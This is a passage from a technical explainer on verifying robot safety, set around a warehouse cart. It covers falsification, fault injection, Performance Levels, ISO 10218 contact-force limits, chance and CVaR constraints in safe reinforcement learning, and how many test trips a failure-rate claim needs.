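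Falsification searches for a run that breaks the constraint, instead of trying to prove that none exists. *D4+* (2025), on dangerous driving manoeuvres, notes that proofs usually scale badly to larger systems and that finding a counterexample may be easier. Falsification can therefore use detailed simulators that are too complicated for a proof.

The search needs a score for how close each run came to failure, which engineers usually call robustness. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes it as how much one could disturb the run before it broke the specification. A negative score means the run is a counterexample. The optimiser simulates a disturbance sequence, scores it, and uses the scores so far to choose the next one. It usually can't follow a gradient to lower scores because the score doesn't change smoothly with the inputs. *D4+* lists alternatives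 such as simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation.

To keep the search manageable, engineers describe each sequence with a few numbers. In an example from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a car starts at rest and the search varies only the throttle and brake. One option is to choose their values at evenly spaced times and connect them with straight lines.

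Suppose the cart's filter assumes that people keep moving at their current speed. The cart then brakes at a gap of 1.4 m if a person is standing still, and at 3.32 m if they are walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. It will pass every test in which the person only stands or only walks. But if a standing person starts walking towards the cart when the gap reaches 1.4 m, the cart hits them 0.4 seconds later while still moving at 1.6 m/s. The person never exceeded the assumed walking speed, so the collision shows that the constraint does not hold.

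A falsifier could find this case by varying when the person starts to walk. The score is the gap left when the cart has stopped, and a negative score means that the cart and the person overlapped in the simulation. If the person starts to walk when the gap is 3 m, the score is −0.32 m. It falls to −1.32 m at 2 m and −1.92 m at 1.4 m, so the falsifier can follow the falling scores to the worst moment.

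*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows how to explain such results by fitting a decision tree to the simulated runs and reading off the conditions that lead to violations. For the cart, the tree might show that the danger arises when someone starts walking while the gap is below 3.3 m, which gives the engineer more information than a single crash.

A search for violations has to use the same bounds as the constraint, or it will find collisions that the constraint doesn't rule out. If the search finds nothing, a violation may still exist in a part of the simulator it didn't cover.

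### Measuring stops and impacts

Someone has to measure the cart's reaction time and braking on the real machine, with the heaviest permitted load and on the worst permitted floor.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out a plan for such measurements. In some trials the testers will press the emergency stop while the robot is walking, and in others they will cut its communications while it moves. They plan to run 20 to 30 trials of each scenario and report the best, average and worst results. High-speed video will show when the robot stops and when it reaches a stable posture, since it could still fall over. All instruments will share one clock, so the testers can measure how much of the delay comes from detection, communication and the robot itself. They will label every figure as specified, configured or measured, so that readers don't mistake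 data sheet numbers for test results.

A 31st stop could be slower than any of the first 30, and how large a margin to add is a statistical question.

For robots that may touch people, testers also measure the force of the contact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a test in which the robot strikes a fixed measuring device. The device contains a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, for example 75 N/mm for a hand and 25 N/mm for a chest, and records at least 1,000 readings per second because the impact is so short. Testers must switch off any speed or force limit that is not a designated safety function, including limits set only in the robot's ordinary program, or else assume the worst case. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) covers test methods for these measurements.

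### Injecting faults

Fault injection shows what happens when part of a machine breaks, which tests on a working machine don't. Testers disturb components or signals while the machine or its simulation is running. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulated copies of their surroundings, specifies the type of safety problem, the fault, its settings and the random seeds for each test, so that others can repeat the test.

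*Failing Gracefully* (2026) simulates dead motors, loose joints, noisy or drifting sensors and failing grippers. Each fault can begin suddenly or gradually and range from minor to critical. Gradual faults are dangerous because each reading still looks plausible. Suppose the cart's speed sensor drifts until it shows 2.0 m/s when the true speed is 2.2 m/s. The cart needs 1.65 m to stop but starts braking 1.4 m from the person, so it hits them at 1 m/s. *Scenario Execution for Robotics* (2024) added noise to a mobile robot's laser scans and removed some of the readings. The robot's estimate of its position got worse as these faults increased.

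Timing faults can do as much damage as wrong readings. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) injected small delays into the control software of the RAVEN II surgical robot. The software missed its deadlines, its calculations of the arm's geometry failed, and the instruments vibrated and moved unintentionally. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022) delayed every message between a robot's software components by a constant amount. The same method would suit the cart, because every delay increases its stopping distance.

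Testers need to decide in advance what counts as a pass. If the specification allows braking as weak as 1.5 m/s², the cart must still satisfy the constraint when testers limit its brakes to that value. If they limit the brakes to 1.0 m/s², the guarantee no longer applies, but they can reasonably require the cart to detect the weak braking and either slow down or not drive.

### "Never", with a permitted failure rate

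Fault injection shows how a machine responds to a failure, but not how often failures occur. Failure rates fall under functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards from failing control systems. "Stop whenever a person is in the protective field" is an absolute rule, but the scanner, computer and brakes that carry it out can fail. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, says that "zero risk" does not exist in technology. Functional safety standards therefore keep the rule absolute and limit how often the equipment enforcing it may fail dangerously.

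They apply this limit to each safety function, such as the protective stop. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification of a safety function must contain, including the event that triggers the function, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the required reliability. The proof depends on the specified response time, because the cart's 1.4 m is correct only if the stop function reacts within 0.2 seconds.

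ISO 13849-1 rates the reliability of a safety function with Performance Levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 rates it with Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that can leave the function unable to act when needed. The PL bands in this table come from ZVEI, and Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives matching bands for SIL. The last column applies each band to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year.

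| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Expected failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 40 to 400 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | below 0.4 |

According to IFA (2017), the research institute of the German accident insurers, designers choose the required Performance Level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, how often and how long people are in the danger zone, and whether a person could still get out of the way.

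A machine with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, running day and night, would average one such failure in 114 years. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the reliability of the components, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. A Performance Level also requires measures against failures with a common cause, such as overheating that disables both channels at once. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026) provides more precise formulas for calculating the rate.

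The fleet works 1,000 × 4,000 = 4 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between PL c and PL d, its operator should expect the protective stop to fail dangerously four times a year.

A failed stop hurts someone only if a person needs it before anyone notices the fault, and even then the person may step aside or the main controller may stop the robot. Four failures a year therefore do not mean four injuries. Suppose each fault stays hidden for 8 working hours and someone needs the stop once every 100 hours on average. A person would then rely on a failed stop about 4 × 8/100 = 0.32 times a year, or about once every three years. If people needed the stop every few minutes, nearly every failure would leave someone in danger.

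The calculation covers only random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. IFA points out that design and software faults are additional. The standards control these faults mainly through rules for development and testing, and DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. The rate doesn't account for wrong assumptions either. For example, the cart may slide into someone on a wet floor while every component is working as specified.

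### ISO 10218:2025

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, applies these ideas in detail. The 2025 edition was its first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including its tools and surroundings. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which is Part 1, avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm fitted with a knife may be dangerous even if it is harmless with a soft gripper.

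Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the limits for Class I: moving parts weighing at most 10 kg, a maximum speed of 250 mm/s and a maximum force of 50 N. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these limits, even without any safety function. All other robots belong to Class II.

Class I robots need only PL b or SIL 1 for their safety functions. In the table, a fleet at PL b could have up to 40 dangerous failures a year, but these robots are too weak and slow to do much harm when a safety function fails. Class II robots generally need PL d or SIL 2. Manufacturers can meet this requirement with a design that tolerates any single fault, as before, or by keeping the rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would mean fewer than 1.8 a year in the fleet.

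The previous edition required PL d and a fault-tolerant design for all safety functions. Part 2 now sets a default level for each function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, PL d applies to the protective stop and to the reduced-speed function, which keeps the robot at or below 250 mm/s. The emergency stop needs only PL c. Designers may choose a different level if they justify it with a more thorough risk assessment. Since September 2026, machines in the EU that follow the standard have been presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

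### How hard a robot may touch someone

Part 2 also limits the force and pressure of contact between robots and people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that Part 2 took these limits unchanged from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limits depend on whether the robot clamps a body part or only bumps into it. DGUV's table allows 140 N on a clamped hand or chest, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the same values. For a passing impact, where the person can move away, both limits double to 280 N. The limit for the face is 65 N, with no higher allowance for passing impacts.

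The pressure limits also apply, and a sharp edge often reaches them before it reaches the force limit. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the pressure limit for clamping is 190 N/cm². An edge that presses evenly on 0.5 cm² reaches this at 95 N, well below the 140 N force limit.

A controller can't directly command the force of a future collision, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them. The energy that compresses the spring is ½μv², where v is the impact speed and μ = m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H). The spring can absorb F²/(2k) before the force reaches the limit F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

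v = F / √(kμ).

Under ISO/TS 15066, m_R is half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load has an m_R of 10 kg. It may strike a chest (k = 25 N/mm, m_H = 40 kg) at up to 0.63 m/s and a free hand (k = 75 N/mm, m_H = 0.6 kg) at up to 1.36 m/s. If the hand is against a table and can't move away, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite, which lowers the limit to 0.32 m/s even if the brief impact is still allowed to reach 280 N. The force must then fall to 140 N or less while the hand remains clamped.

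The kind of contact the designer assumes therefore matters a great deal. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a study of how engineers interpret the specification, found that the specification distinguishes the two kinds in two different ways. One definition depends only on whether the body part can move away, while the other also considers how long the contact lasts. A brief squeeze against a wall can count as clamping under the first definition but not under the second. The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. Zanella and colleagues warn that the "half the moving mass" rule is often too cautious but underestimates the mass in some arm positions, which makes the calculated speed limit too high.

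The limits are absolute, but their values came from measurements on a sample of people. DGUV explains that researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful, and set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the results. Three quarters of the measured thresholds were therefore at or below the limit, so contact at the limit would hurt most of the volunteers at least slightly. The force limits came from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries.

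Later experiments disagree about the limits in ISO/TS 15066. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below them, so a robot can comply fully with the force limit and still cause pain. However, its subjects could bear forces above the limits, and very few had even minor bruises. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found that results vary considerably between studies because the contact conditions differ. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that researchers have since measured limits for impacts directly and submitted the results for the next revision.

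ISO 10218 covers only workplaces where the public is excluded and everyone present is a working adult. Both Part 1 and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) exclude consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and medical and military robots. Part 1 also excludes the driving hazards of a robot arm mounted on a driverless truck, so it would cover an arm on the warehouse cart but not the cart's movement through the aisles. A humanoid sold for housework is outside the standard, even if an identical one in a factory has to comply.

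## Statistical constraints: limits on averages, probabilities and bad outcomes

ISO 13849-1 treats a safety rule as absolute but allows the equipment that enforces it a limited failure rate. A statistical constraint instead limits how often the robot's behaviour may break the rule. It might, for example, allow the warehouse cart to touch a person in at most one run in a thousand.

### Five ways to write the limit

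A run is a stretch of operation with a defined start and end, such as one trip from the loading dock to a shelf. At each step k, the robot incurs a safety cost qₖ of zero or more. For example, qₖ is 1 if the cart is touching a person and 0 if not. The total cost of the run is C = Σqₖ. C is random because people and floors differ from run to run, and each constraint limits a different property of C's distribution.

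| Constraint | Formula | Meaning for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | Runs average at most d steps of contact |
| Chance constraint per step | P(c(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every k | At any given step, the probability of contact is at most δ |
| Chance constraint per run | P(c(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for all k) ≥ 1 − δ | At most a share δ of runs include any contact |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The worst share α of runs average at most d steps of contact |
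| Almost-sure budget | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | No run has more than d steps of contact, except with probability zero |

The survey by Wachi and colleagues defines the expected-cost limit, the per-run chance constraint and the almost-sure budget this way. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also lists the per-step version.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compute it for α = 0.1 by running a policy 100 times and averaging the ten highest costs. The general formula is CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1, where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of runs do not exceed. Some papers use the opposite notation. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*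 (2026), α = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of runs.

An almost-sure budget of zero depends on a probability distribution, while the hard constraint it resembles depends on bounds. If nobody in the distribution ever turns around in front of the cart, a policy can meet the budget and still hit someone who does. A hard constraint covers that person as long as they stay within the assumed walking speed.

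The almost-sure budget has the practical advantage that a controller can check it at every step. The controller starts with a budget of d, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and never takes a step whose cost would exceed what is left. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) converts the budget into a per-step limit in this way for robots such as Mars rovers. A limit that holds only on average is unsuitable for these robots because a single violation could be catastrophic.

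### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the cart's developers have trained two policies. Policy A brushes against someone for one step in 10% of runs. Policy B pins someone for ten steps in 1% of runs.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Runs with any contact | 10% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
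| Highest cost of any run | 1 | 10 |

An expected-cost limit does not distinguish between policies A and B. A chance constraint that allows contact in 5% of runs accepts B and rules out A. A limit of 5 on the average cost over the worst 1% of runs accepts A and rules out B, as does an almost-sure budget of 5.

CVaR doesn't distinguish the policies at α = 10%, because nine tenths of B's worst 10% of runs contain no contact. CVaR reveals a rare disaster only if α is about as small as the disaster's probability.

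Which policy is safer depends on how much worse it is to be pinned than brushed. If a brush is harmless, policy A is safer, even though it touches people ten times as often.

### A limit per step and a limit per run

A 99% probability of safety is a much weaker guarantee when it applies to each step than when it applies to a whole run. At 50 commands per second, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds. If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, the whole run is free of violations with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,000.

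Steps are rarely independent in practice. Suppose the cart's scanner is dirty in 1% of runs, and the cart violates the limit at every step of those runs and never in the others. Each step then has a 99% chance of being safe, and 99% of runs are safe throughout. If every run instead has violations at exactly ten of its 1,000 steps, chosen at random, each step has the same 99% chance of being safe, but no run is safe throughout. The per-step probability is therefore of little use for judging whole runs unless one also knows how violations cluster.

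An average over runs can also hide differences between starting points. In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) argue that an expected-cost limit may let low costs at some moments offset a high cost at another. They instead require a minimum probability of safety at every step and from every permitted starting state. They call this a "hard" chance constraint, although it still allows violations with a stated probability.

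### From an average to a probability

Most training methods limit an average, while the specification often calls for a probability per run. The cart's contact budget has already shown how the first can imply the second. The general rule behind it is the union bound, by which the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of the events' probabilities:

P(unsafe at some step) ≤ Σ P(unsafe at step k) = E[number of unsafe steps].

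The sum of the per-step probabilities can exceed the true probability that a run is unsafe at one or more steps, because it counts a run twice if the run is unsafe at two steps. This bound guarantees a limit of 1% over 500 steps only if the average probability of an unsafe step is at most 0.01/500 = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

An appendix to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a cost for training. In a run of n steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/n and each safe step has a cost of −δ/n. With n = 500 and δ = 1%, a run with no unsafe steps totals −0.01 and a run with one totals 0.99. The average total is at or below zero only if there is, on average, at most one unsafe step per hundred runs.

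Meeting the limit on the average guarantees meeting the limit per run, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a walking robot falls in 0.5% of runs and then lies in an unsafe position for 50 steps. It satisfies the 1% limit per run, but it averages 0.25 unsafe steps, which is 25 times the permitted 0.01. A training method that uses the average would reject this policy until it fell in no more than 0.02% of runs. The 1% limit per run guarantees only that the average is at most 5 unsafe steps, since a policy could be unsafe throughout 1% of its runs.

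The bound also assumes that every step counts equally. Many training methods multiply the cost at step k by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, the last of 500 steps counts about 150 times less than the first. The appendix shows that the guaranteed failure probability then rises from δ to κδ, where

κ = (1 − γⁿ) / (n(1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹).

For these values κ is about 30. A nominal limit of 10% therefore guarantees only that the failure probability is below 300%, which is true of any policy. Developers can restore the 10% guarantee by dividing the nominal limit by κ, but the stricter limit will rule out more policies.

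### Training a policy under a limit

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. Training software runs it many times, mostly in simulation, and changes the network's parameters to increase the average reward for doing the task. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average safety cost is at most a limit d.

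The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ. It maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost − d),

and raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below. Suppose d is 25. One policy earns a reward of 100 at a cost of 40, and another earns 80 at a cost of 20. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 92.5 and the second 82.5. With λ = 2, they score 70 and 90. At λ = 1 they tie, so the second wins for any larger λ.

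This method is simple, but it doesn't prevent violations, because λ starts to rise only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, point out that such methods can violate the limit during training, which is a problem for a physical machine. Tetteh and Fleming add that λ responds only to the average, so it would treat policies A and B the same. When the policy is a neural network, the method doesn't even guarantee that the average will meet the limit.

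*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced CPO, a method that checks the limit before each update. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, within a "trust region", because the estimates come from runs of the old policy and become unreliable for policies far from it.

CPO has a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit, but the bound is loose. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version in which the overshoot is at most √(2r)γ/(1 − γ)² times a measure of how much the new policy's choices change the expected cost, where r is the size of the trust region. With r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that factor is about 1,400. The bound also leaves out errors in the cost estimates. The practical version of CPO simplifies the calculation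 further, and Mestres and colleagues note that it may violate the limit during training.

Robust safe gradient flow aims to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Its authors call this property "anytime" safety, and Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as returning a safe policy no matter when training stops. Let V₀(θ) be the objective to minimise, such as the negative of the average reward, and let V₁(θ) be the average safety cost minus its limit, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The method picks the parameter change ξ closest to the one that would improve the objective fastest, −∇V₀, subject to

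αV₁ + ∇V₁ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0.

Without the last term, this is the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −αh with h = −V₁. The method works like a barrier filter, but it corrects updates to the policy's parameters instead of correcting the robot's commands. The last term keeps the updates small to allow for the curvature of V₁.

For example, suppose the average cost is 0.02 below its limit and rises by 0.5 for each unit of change in a single parameter. An update based on reward alone would change the parameter by 0.2 and put the policy 0.08 over the limit. With α = β = 1, the method shortens the change to 0.039, which uses almost all of the margin without exceeding it.

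In practice, V₁ and its gradient are estimated from a finite number of runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore proves the weaker result that, if the first policy is safe, then with high probability later ones exceed the limit by at most a small amount. That amount shrinks with more runs per update and with less systematic error in the estimates.

This can require many runs. Suppose training takes 6,000 updates, each run's safety score lies between −1 and 1, and the developers want the theorem to hold throughout training with 94% confidence. Estimating V₁ to within 0.01 would then take about 258,000 runs per update. The theorem requires additional runs for the gradient, and their number grows with the number of parameters in the network.

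### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The researchers trained all policies in simulation and then ran them on the real robots without further training. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, and every episode lasted ten seconds.

| Task | What counted as safe | Permitted share of violating episodes | Steps per episode |
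|---|---|---|---|
| G1 walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, tilt at most 0.35 rad sideways and 0.5 rad forwards or backwards, pressure point within the feet's support area | 10% | 500 |
| G1 squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% | 500 |
| G1 crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% | 500 |
| Crazyflie flying to changing targets | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 5% | 1,000 |

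The main comparison was with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm with no built-in safety limit. In walking, the new method led to substantially fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. In squatting and crawling, it respected the height limits while PPO did not. With the drone, it kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned a similar reward. PPO with added safety penalties gave up safety for reward on the drone task, and its training became unstable when the researchers increased the penalties.

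The most thorough comparison was on the squatting task, where the new method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and earned nearly the same reward. But plain PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as the new method once the researchers had found the right weight for the penalty. That weight varies greatly from task to task, so the practical benefit of the new method was that they didn't have to search for it.

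The researchers acknowledge that their experiments depart from the theory. When they used the probability constraint directly, scoring each whole episode as pass or fail, learning tended to stall, and they suspect the signal was too sparse. They switched to the step-by-step cost from the union bound and smoothed it, so that a robot in the safe set earns more credit the further it stays from the edge. They also did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs and the size of updates, and they call the guaranteed probabilities loose compared with the safety they observed.

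The bound is loose at the settings used. The G1 policies used γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, which give a meaningless bound of 300% on the failure probability. For the drone's 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300. Each update also estimated the safety cost from segments of only 24 or 32 steps per simulated robot, at most about two thirds of a second of movement, rather than whole episodes. The evidence that these policies are safe is therefore the violation rate measured in simulation. For the real robots, the paper reports successful demonstrations but no violation rate.

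### Rare failures and expensive tails

Tangri and Calliess explain why rare failures are hard to learn from. If a share p of runs violate the limit and the software collects a batch of N runs per update, the relative variance of the estimated violation rate is roughly 1/(pN). With p = 2% and N = 1,000, a batch contains about 20 violations and the estimate is typically off by about a fifth. With p = 0.01% and the same N, nine out of ten batches contain no violations, so most updates receive no information about safety. CVaR has the same problem because its estimate uses only the worst few runs.

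A common remedy is to start assigning a cost before any harm occurs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* uses two distance thresholds so that the policy gets a warning signal before the robot collides.

Tangri and Calliess instead estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost from all runs and apply Cantelli's inequality:

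P(C ≥ L) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (L − μ)²), for a limit L above μ.

This holds for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For example, if the average cost is 50 and the limit is 150, a standard deviation of about 14 guarantees that at most 2% of runs reach the limit.

They tested this on three simulated tasks with 30 seeds each, and allowed 2% of runs to exceed the cost limit. CPO, trained on the pass-or-fail signal, exceeded it in 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1% of runs. The Cantelli method exceeded it in 0.2%, 1.1% and 1.6%, but in the first task, a walking robot with an energy limit, it earned a reward of 81, compared with CPO's 203. Assuming a bell curve would have been less cautious, but it would have predicted violations in about one run in a billion on that task, roughly two million times fewer than occurred.

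Training with a 2% limit thus doesn't ensure that the finished policy meets it, and the same is true of limits on the average. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per run. Most of the policies exceeded the budget on average, and the worst 10% of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. CPO was the exception on one task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139 and it hardly completed the task.

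Stricter methods limit the worst runs directly. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of these methods in 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards. The policies stopped doing the task before their worst runs came within the budget. Several methods did much better on simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, keeping even the worst 10% of runs within budget while earning a high reward.

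Their explanation is that a method can control the worst runs only if the policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and productive. A runner can keep below the speed limit, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have to choose between reaching its target and avoiding the hazards. The evidence is suggestive at best, because all the successes were on speed-limit tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so something else about navigation could be responsible. Even so, it is useful to check the reward along with the safety figures, because a robot can score well on safety by standing still.

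### What the specification has to fix

"The cart is 99.99% safe" is too vague to be a constraint. A usable version might be "The cart touches a person in at most one trip in 10,000, where a trip lasts up to ten minutes and trips follow the mix of aisles, loads and shifts recorded at this warehouse." Changing the event, the trip length or the mix of trips would change what "one in 10,000" means.

A violation rate depends on the distribution of conditions the system operates in. Suppose a cart violates its safety constraint in 0.1% of trips through empty aisles and 9.1% of trips through busy ones. If 10% of trips go through busy aisles, the overall rate is 1%. In a warehouse where half of them do, the same cart has a rate of 4.6% and no longer meets a 1% limit on violations.

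How strict a probability limit is depends on the period it covers. An hour contains 360 ten-second runs, so if each run has a 1% chance of a violation and the runs are independent, only 2.7% of hours pass without one. The G1's limit of 10% per ten-second episode allows a violating episode every 100 seconds on average. That is reasonable for research on posture, where a violation may only mean that the robot dipped too low, but it would be useless as a limit on hitting people.

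The effect of a cost limit depends on the unit of cost. If the cost counts time steps in contact, raising the control rate from 50 to 100 steps per second doubles the cost of the same collision. Counting collisions avoids this, but then a light touch counts as much as a crushing impact. If the limit is on average cost per step, a robot can lower that average by adding harmless steps to the end of a run.

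A statistical constraint usually has two thresholds. One defines a violation, such as contact or coming within 10 cm, and the other limits how often violations may occur. The drone's 5% figure applies to coming too close to an obstacle, so its collision rate could be much lower.

Wachi and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to meet the limit by the end of training from those that also guarantee it during training. The guarantee during training hardly matters in simulation, but it is essential if a robot learns among people. Even this "anytime" safety allows violations at the permitted rate. Training the G1 to squat took about 590 million simulated steps, equivalent to 1.2 million ten-second episodes. If the limit allowed violations in 10% of episodes, about 120,000 episodes could have contained one even if every intermediate policy met the constraint.

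### When an average is the right limit

A limit on the average works well when harm adds up and a better run can offset a bad one, as with brake wear or electricity costs. If the cart brakes hard 40 times on Monday and 10 times on Tuesday, its pads wear as much as if it had braked hard 25 times each day. The operator cares about the total, which the average predicts well over thousands of trips.

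Energy use can also require a stricter limit than an average. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. A car that needs 80% of its charge on most trips and 120% on a few has an acceptable average but leaves some drivers stranded. The limit therefore has to apply to each trip, either as an almost-sure budget or as a chance constraint.

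Averaging is also a problem for injuries because one person's safe trip doesn't compensate another for being crushed. Assigning injuries a higher cost would let an expected-cost limit rule out policy B. If pinning a person costs 1,000 units instead of 10, policy B averages 10 units per run and policy A averages 0.1. But someone has to justify the figure of 1,000, and policy B's average then depends almost entirely on an event that happens in 1% of runs. More than a third of 100-run tests of policy B would contain no such event and would give an average cost of zero.

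## How much test data a statistical constraint needs

Suppose the warehouse cart may touch a person in at most one trip in 1,000, and it completes 1,000 test trips without touching anyone. This is weak evidence that the cart meets the requirement, because a cart with a 1 in 1,000 chance of touching someone on each trip would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without contact.

A test result needs both a failure probability and a confidence level. The failure probability is the share of the cart's trips with contact. In a test with 95% confidence, a cart whose failure probability is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

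### The zero-failure rule

If the cart fails with probability p on each trip and the trips are independent, it completes n trips without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05 when p equals the limit, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

A limit of one violation in 1,000 trips requires 2,995 test trips without a violation. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000, which is 5,000 hours of driving if each trip lasts ten minutes.

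The rule also works for rates per hour. Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, the threshold for Performance Level e, takes about 30 million hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years to accumulate that many.

A failure during the test doesn't rule out a pass if the plan allows for it, but the test must be longer. To allow one failure, testers need the probability of zero or one failures to be at most 5% at the limit:

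(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 4,750 trips.

| Failures in the test | Trips needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Observed failures per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.59 |

To pass reliably, a cart has to fail much less often than its limit allows. One that fails in 1 trip in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, passes the 3,000-trip test only 74% of the time. If the testers plan 4,750 trips and allow one failure, it passes 92% of the time.

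A pass at 95% confidence doesn't mean the cart has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Suppose a company tests 100 cart designs, of which 95 touch someone in one trip in 1,000 and five never touch anyone. About five of the bad designs will pass the 3,000-trip test by luck, along with the five good ones, so about half the designs that pass are bad. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, similarly argues that confidence in a driverless car after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence the design deserved beforehand.

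### Exact binomial intervals

Testers often want a range for the failure rate instead of a pass or a fail. They can compute one with the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. For k failures in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of the intervals computed this way contain it.

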